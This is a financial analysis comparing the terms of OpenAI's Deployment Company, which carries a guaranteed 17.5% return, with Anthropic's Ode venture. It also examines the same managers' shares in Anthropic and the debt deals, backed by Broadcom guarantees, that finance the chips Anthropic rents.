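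Brookfield's statements leave little doubt that the 17.5% return is annual. A total gain of 17.5% over five years would be only about 3.3% a year, far below the returns Brookfield described. Ranjan said the minimum return was above the 15% that his company aims for. His finance chief, Jaspreet Dehl, put the company's target range at 15% to 20% and said on the July call, recorded in Brookfield Business Corporation's *Q2 2026 Results Conference Call & Webcast* (2026), that the guaranteed return was within that range.

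It is less certain that the return compounds, meaning that each year's 17.5% is calculated on the original money plus earlier gains. Without compounding, $100 million would earn $17.5 million a year and return $187.5 million after five years. That equals a compound rate of about 13.4%, below Brookfield's 15% target, so the guarantee either compounds or pays out in cash every year. Annual payments on $4 billion would total $700 million, a large sum for a new services company to pay, so compounding is more likely.

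### $100 million in each company

An investor with $100 million could have bought about 6.7% of Ode or 0.7% of the Deployment Company. The table shows what each stake would be worth after five years. It assumes that neither company issues more shares, that the 17.5% compounds, that OpenAI can pay, and that investors in the Deployment Company can take their ordinary share of its value instead of the guarantee if the share is worth more.

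| Value of the company after five years | $100 million in Ode | $100 million in the Deployment Company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | $224 million |
| $1.5 billion | $100 million | $224 million |
| $3.4 billion | About $224 million | $224 million |
| $10 billion | $667 million | $224 million |
| $50 billion | $3.3 billion | $357 million, or less if the cap is lower |

Ode must be worth about $3.4 billion, a little more than twice its starting valuation, for its investors to do as well as OpenAI's investors do in the worst case. If the 17.5% turns out to be a total gain, the minimum would be $117.5 million, and Ode would need to be worth only about $1.8 billion to match it.

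Ode is the better investment in every row of the table with a final value above $3.4 billion, partly because the table compares the two companies at the same final value and the Deployment Company started at a much higher valuation. If both companies grew tenfold, Ode would be worth $15 billion and the Deployment Company $140 billion, and either stake would be worth $1 billion before any cap.

The cap could matter a lot in that case. A cap of three times the original investment would limit the stake in the Deployment Company to $300 million, which it would reach when the company was worth $42 billion. Any further gain would go to OpenAI and any other ordinary shareholders. Ode's investors would pass $300 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion.

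Which deal is better depends on how likely Ode is to succeed. Suppose Ode will be worth either $10 billion or nothing in five years. An investor who cares only about the average result should prefer Ode if its chance of success is more than about one in three. A pension fund that dislikes large losses would want a higher chance.

The guarantee could also benefit fund managers. A manager whose carried interest is 20% of the profit, once investors have received 8% a year, would collect about $25 million on a $100 million stake that returned $224 million. The manager would earn that even if the Deployment Company failed, as long as OpenAI paid and the rest of the fund had done well enough. A manager whose stake in Ode became worthless would earn no carried interest on it.

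### What OpenAI could owe

At 17.5% compounded for five years, the investors' $4 billion grows to about $9 billion. OpenAI might not have to pay all of that itself. The investors hold preferred equity, so they have first claim on the Deployment Company's value, and OpenAI has to make up only the shortfall. The next table shows how this could work, assuming the owners can sell the company for the value shown.

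| Value of the Deployment Company after five years | Investors receive | OpenAI pays from its own funds | Left for OpenAI and other ordinary shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9 billion | $9 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $9 billion | $4 billion | Nothing |
| $14 billion | $9 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |
| $50 billion | $14.3 billion, or less if the cap is lower | Nothing | $35.7 billion or more |

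The guarantee can be expensive for OpenAI even if it never has to make a cash payment. In the third row, the Deployment Company is still worth its starting $14 billion. With common equity, the investors would receive $4 billion and the ordinary shareholders would keep $10 billion. The guarantee moves another $5 billion to the investors. It stops costing OpenAI anything only when the company is worth more than about $31 billion, because the investors' 29% would then be worth more than $9 billion without the guarantee.

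The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* put OpenAI's exposure at up to $700 million a year. That is 17.5% of $4 billion, which is correct for the first year, but with compounding the amount added in the fifth year would be about $1.3 billion. The estimate also leaves out the $4 billion itself, which OpenAI would have to repay if the Deployment Company had spent it without producing anything of value.

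OpenAI could probably afford the full $9 billion. It lost more than that from operations in the third quarter of 2026 alone, when it lost $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026), a Russian report that cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI covers such losses by raising money from investors, and it had just raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which makes $9 billion about 0.7% of the company's value.

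But the Deployment Company is most likely to fail if businesses stop wanting OpenAI's models. OpenAI might then have to pay while it is losing revenue, and it might find it hard to raise money. An investor in the Deployment Company is therefore also betting on OpenAI's finances in 2031. None of the reports says whether OpenAI has set aside money to back its promise.

The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) compares the stake to something a credit fund might buy, because its return has a fixed minimum and a cap. The comparison fits well if the company does badly or moderately well, since the investors get the same amount in both cases, as a lender would. But a lender would not usually share in the gains if the company did very well, and few lenders could charge a borrower of OpenAI's size 17.5%.

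### Firms that declined

Vinn and Hu named only Thoma Bravo among the private equity firms that turned down both OpenAI and Anthropic. They relied on one person familiar with the firm's decision, and Thoma Bravo declined to comment.

Besides Orlando Bravo's doubts about long-run profits, Vinn and Hu's sources said that firms that declined had wider worries about the deals' economics and flexibility.

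These worries are easy to understand in Anthropic's case, since it offered no minimum return, but harder to explain in OpenAI's. An investor guaranteed 17.5% a year needs OpenAI to be able to pay, even if the Deployment Company is not profitable. OpenAI may not have offered Thoma Bravo the same terms it offered TPG. Thoma Bravo may also have cared more about flexibility, because the money is tied up for five years and an investor may feel some pressure to steer its companies towards OpenAI.

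The investors who joined say they kept that freedom. TPG told Bloomberg that its companies could use other AI providers, according to Private Equity Wire. When an analyst asked whether the agreement limited Brookfield's ability to invest in deploying other AI models, Ranjan said it did not. That answer seems to conflict with the reported bar on backing both companies, unless the bar covers only Anthropic's venture by name or Brookfield negotiated an exception.

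Several other large private equity firms, including Carlyle, KKR and EQT, are on neither list of investors. Axios asked whether these three would join later or see more value in staying independent. No public evidence shows that any of them refused an offer.

### Why OpenAI offered a guarantee

OpenAI may have had to offer a guarantee because too few firms wanted the shares without one. Reuters reported in March that Anthropic was widely seen as having stronger adoption among corporate clients, and both companies were approaching private equity firms at the same time. Vinn and Hu described OpenAI's offer as sweeter than Anthropic's, and the guaranteed return as significantly higher than preferred equity usually carries. OpenAI also offered early access to its newest models. The Next Web took the guarantee as a sign of how urgently OpenAI wanted business customers.

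OpenAI raised more than $4 billion, nearly three times as much as Anthropic's venture, which suggests that demand was strong, at least on the terms it offered. Brookfield Business Corporation had planned to put in $150 million of Brookfield's $500 million but ended up with only $100 million. Dehl explained that the company had passed part of its stake to institutional partners, whose demand was very strong. Those partners were buying a stake with a guaranteed return, so their interest does not show that they would have bought common equity at the same price.

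On the other reading, the guarantee was fair given what OpenAI got in return. A person familiar with the plans told the Financial Times that OpenAI would benefit from "patient capital", because the investors could not take their money out for five years. OpenAI kept control, most of the ownership and any gains above the cap. It also got quick access to customers, since its investors and consulting partners back more than 2,000 businesses.

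OpenAI does not seem to have needed the investors' cash. It had raised $110 billion in February at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to The Next Web. At that price, it could have raised another $4 billion by selling about 0.5% of itself, and owned all of the Deployment Company without giving any guarantees. It more likely brought in private equity firms for access to customers, as Anthropic did.

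Access alone does not explain the guarantee, though, because Anthropic got access to hundreds of companies without offering one. Anthropic's investors put up 80% of the money and reportedly received 80% of the shares, while OpenAI's investors put up nearly all of the money and received 29%. Few investors would put up that much for 29% of the common equity in a company with almost no customers, so OpenAI had to offer them something more, and it offered the guarantee.

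The two readings therefore differ less than they seem to. Demand for the shares was probably weak at a valuation of $10 billion, and OpenAI chose to add a guarantee rather than cut the price. The higher valuation mainly lets OpenAI keep more of the profit if the Deployment Company succeeds. OpenAI did not need it to stay in control, because with $4 billion of new money, any pre-money valuation above $4 billion would have left it with a majority, and super-voting shares could have given it control with a smaller stake.

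OpenAI could gain more than Anthropic but has taken a much larger risk. If the Deployment Company is worth $50 billion in five years, OpenAI's share could be worth about $36 billion, while Anthropic's 20% of an equally valuable Ode would be worth $10 billion. If both companies fail, Anthropic loses its $300 million, while OpenAI loses the $500 million of shares it contributed and owes its investors about $9 billion.

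## The same managers' shares in Anthropic and loans for its chips

Several of Ode's investors have put far more money into Anthropic than into Ode. Blackstone, GIC and Sequoia own shares in Anthropic itself. Apollo and Blackstone have led about $35 billion of financing for chips that Anthropic rents.

### The Series H round

On 28 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion in its Series H funding round. The post-money valuation was $965 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), so the round's investors bought about 6.7% of the company. Sequoia was one of four lead investors, and GIC was one of six co-leads. Anthropic listed Blackstone among the other significant investors. It did not publish how much each firm paid.

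Large cloud computing companies had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon. The remaining $50 billion came from other investors.

Anthropic's prospectus did not name most shareholders with less than 5%, so figures for the managers' stakes come from press reports. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, citing Bloomberg, reported that GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic since 2025 and Sequoia $3 billion. Both are among the four investors that put an average of about $75 million each into Ode. If each invested that average, GIC has put about 60 times as much into Anthropic as into Ode, and Sequoia 40 times.

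Blackstone's stake in Anthropic was reportedly about $1 billion in February, including $200 million it had recently added. The stake was more than three times Blackstone's commitment to the venture, and the firm bought more Anthropic shares in May.

Anthropic did not list the other five outside investors in Ode among the significant investors in its Series H, but the list was incomplete. Goldman's growth equity team had invested in Anthropic in 2025. Brookfield joined the Series H, although it is also a lead investor in OpenAI's Deployment Company.

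Asianet Newsable calculated that Anthropic would be worth about $1.4 trillion at $78 a share, including roughly $90 billion of shares on sale. At the final price of $83, the shares that existed before the listing were worth about $1.4 trillion. That is about 45% more than in the Series H round in May, if Anthropic issued few other shares in between. If Sequoia bought its whole $3 billion stake at the May price, it gained about $1.35 billion on paper in six months, nearly as much as all of Ode's investors committed to the venture.

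A stake in Anthropic gives these firms little control. The seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of shareholder votes, so they can win an ordinary vote even if every other shareholder opposes them.

### How the chip lease works

Anthropic rents most of its computing power. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started.

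Apollo and Blackstone financed one large set of chips for Anthropic to rent. The chips are TPUs, which Google designed for AI and Broadcom produces in partnership with it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the arrangement in detail:

1. Apollo's Atlas SP Partners set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold these chips and the debt that paid for them.
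2. Investors lend to the vehicle by buying its notes, which are promises to repay with interest.
3. The vehicle buys racks of TPUs as they become ready. The lenders release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, so the debt grows roughly in line with the equipment.
4. Anthropic rents the racks for five years and runs them in data centres that it leases through a company called Fluidstack.
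5. The vehicle uses Anthropic's rent to pay the interest and repay the notes.

The vehicle owns the chips and owes the debt. Anthropic owes only the rent, though it has promised to pay that for five years.

In late May, before the deal closed, The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) put the debt at roughly $36 billion. On 9 June Apollo (2026) announced that it was leading a $35 billion financing, in partnership with Blackstone and several banks. The notes add up to $34.5 billion. The vehicle also has about $800 million from its own shareholders, according to *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter that compared press reports with company filings.

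The lenders hold three kinds of note. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, gave the same amounts and interest rates as Epoch AI:

| Notes | Amount | Annual interest | Does Broadcom guarantee them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If the vehicle runs short of money, it repays the senior notes before the junior ones. Junior lenders earn 2.75 percentage points a year more than A2 lenders for taking this extra risk. If they would lose everything in a default, the extra interest is worthwhile only if they think the chance of default is below about 2.5% a year. If they expected to recover half, they could accept a chance of about 5%.

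Other investors took about half of the debt, according to Quartz. If Apollo and Blackstone kept the rest, they hold about $17 billion between them. Blackstone is lending through its credit and insurance business, while Apollo described itself as a principal investor and cited the strength of its balance sheet. The notes pay fixed interest, which suits an insurer better than shares in Ode would.

Goldman Sachs advised Apollo on the deal and helped sell the A2 notes, so it earned fees from financing Anthropic's chips as well as from underwriting the company's listing.

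### What Anthropic pays

The companies have not published the rent, but the debt gives a rough idea of it. If the vehicle borrows the full $34.5 billion at once and US government bonds yield 4%, the average interest rate would be about 6%. If Anthropic's rent repays the debt with interest in equal annual amounts over five years, the rent would be about $8.2 billion a year. Anthropic would pay about $41 billion in total, including $6.4 billion in interest.

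The true figure will differ because the racks arrive in stages and the vehicle's shareholders will also want a profit. The rent could also be lower if the parties expect the chips to be worth something after five years. On this estimate, Anthropic's $300 million contribution to the venture would pay for about two weeks' rent on these chips, and the full $1.5 billion for a little over two months.

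### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

Broadcom (2026) disclosed in its quarterly report that on 8 June it had agreed to guarantee a customer's lease payments over five-year terms, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. It did not name the customer, but the date and terms match the Anthropic deal.

The $29 billion is less than the $30 billion of senior notes. A likely reason is that Anthropic will start paying before the last racks arrive, so the vehicle may never owe the full $30 billion at once. Broadcom said its exposure would rise as racks arrived and fall as the customer paid.

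If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease and use the chips or find another tenant, or it could have the racks sold. The sale proceeds would go first to the senior lenders, then to the junior lenders, and last to the vehicle's shareholders. Broadcom would cover any shortfall on the senior lenders' notes.

Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the vehicle still owes $20 billion on the senior notes and $4.5 billion on the junior ones. The table shows who would receive what at different resale prices, ignoring unpaid interest and the cost of the sale.

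| Racks sell for | Senior lenders receive | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders receive | Vehicle's shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $26 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $22 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | $2 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nothing | $20 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

The senior lenders get all their money back in every row, as long as Broadcom can pay. It probably could today, because its operations generated about $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter to early May. At that rate, it would generate the maximum $29 billion in a little over eight months.

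Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI falls sharply. Other AI companies would then need fewer chips, so the used racks would sell for less. Broadcom's own sales would suffer at the same time, since its five largest end customers account for about 45% of its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors points out that no filing gives a resale value for the chips, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $29 billion Broadcom would recover.

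### More loans after June

In October, Blackstone and three banks, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley, agreed to a second, larger deal of the same kind. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reported that another new vehicle would buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. About $43.5 billion of the $63 billion is senior debt with Broadcom's support, which leaves about $19.5 billion of junior debt.

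Blackstone took a large part of the riskier, junior debt. Earlier in October, when the planned total was $60 billion, The Business Times' *Broadcom amassing US$60 billion to fund chips for Anthropic* reported that Blackstone was committing $9 billion from various funds to the junior debt. That is 30 times its commitment to the venture.

Broadcom has also agreed to give Anthropic credit directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes it. The interest is normally 9% a year and is added to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The rate is close to the 8.5% on the junior notes from June, which suggests that lenders charged roughly 8.5%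 to 9% to lend to Anthropic without a guarantor in the first half of 2026.

Broadcom's guarantees are accumulating. The credit rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would rise if it backed several such deals in a short period. Each new guarantee also makes the existing ones slightly less valuable to lenders, because they all depend on Broadcom.

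### Asset managers' wider lending to AI

Apollo and Blackstone intend the June deal to be the first of many. They and Broadcom said the platform behind it should support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2028, for AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI (Broadcom, 2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first $35 billion pays for a little over one gigawatt of equipment, so 20 gigawatts at the same price could cost up to about $700 billion.

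Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has a similar plan. In August it announced a partnership with six large finance firms, including Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion for AI, according to The Business Times. Some of that money would help customers buy Nvidia's chips. Both figures are goals, and the firms have so far committed only part of the money.

Epoch AI counted about $15.2 billion of debt for five data centre projects that Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic's use. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The data centre debt and the June chip deal add up to nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion.

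Lenders were therefore willing to finance Anthropic before its revenue grew rapidly, though mostly with a larger company's guarantee. The $4.5 billion of junior notes is the best evidence of how much they would lend without a guarantee.

### The venture's share of the money

The table compares the venture's $1.5 billion with the larger deals.

| Deal | Size | The venture's $1.5 billion as a percentage |
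|---|---|---|
| Series H | $65 billion | 2.3% |
| Series H without the cloud companies' earlier commitments | $50 billion | 3.0% |
| June chip lease | About $35 billion | 4.3% |
| October chip lease | $63 billion | 2.4% |
| Series H and both chip leases | About $163 billion | 0.9% |

These percentages exaggerate the difference for Ode's investors, because many other firms bought shares in Series H and many other lenders financed the chips. For Blackstone, Ode is a minor investment compared with its other Anthropic deals. Hellman & Friedman and Leonard Green are not named as investors in Series H or as lenders in either chip deal, so Ode may be their main investment connected to Anthropic.

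### Three different risks

A lender to the chip vehicle has a contract for fixed payments, a claim on the racks and, if it holds senior notes, Broadcom's guarantee. It gains nothing more if Anthropic becomes far more valuable. A shareholder in Anthropic has no promised payment but owns part of the whole company, including its earnings from selling Claude. An Ode shareholder's return depends on one services business hiring good engineers and charging enough for their work.

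The table follows $100 million in each investment through three invented cases. It assumes that neither Anthropic nor Ode issues more shares.

| What happens | A2 notes | Anthropic shares | Ode shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic triples in value and Ode fails | $100 million plus 5.75% a year on what is still owed | $300 million | Nothing |
| Anthropic halves in value and Ode triples | $100 million plus 5.75% a year on what is still owed | $50 million | $300 million |
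| Anthropic collapses and Ode survives at half its value | The same, if the chip sale and Broadcom cover the debt | Nothing | $50 million |

The first case is quite plausible, since businesses could buy large amounts of Claude and install it themselves or hire Accenture to do it. Anthropic would then prosper without Ode. The second could happen if competition forced down the price of AI models, because Ode's costs would fall while businesses still needed help using the models.

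The third is less likely to go that well for Ode, which relies so heavily on Anthropic's name, staff and products that it might have to rebuild much of its business while its clients looked for other suppliers.

Blackstone is the only investor in Ode that is also reported to hold both shares in Anthropic and loans for Anthropic's chips. The loans would protect it somewhat if Anthropic's shares fell but the company kept paying rent. They would protect it much less if Anthropic defaulted, because the $9 billion Blackstone committed in October was for junior debt, which ranks behind about $43.5 billion of senior loans.
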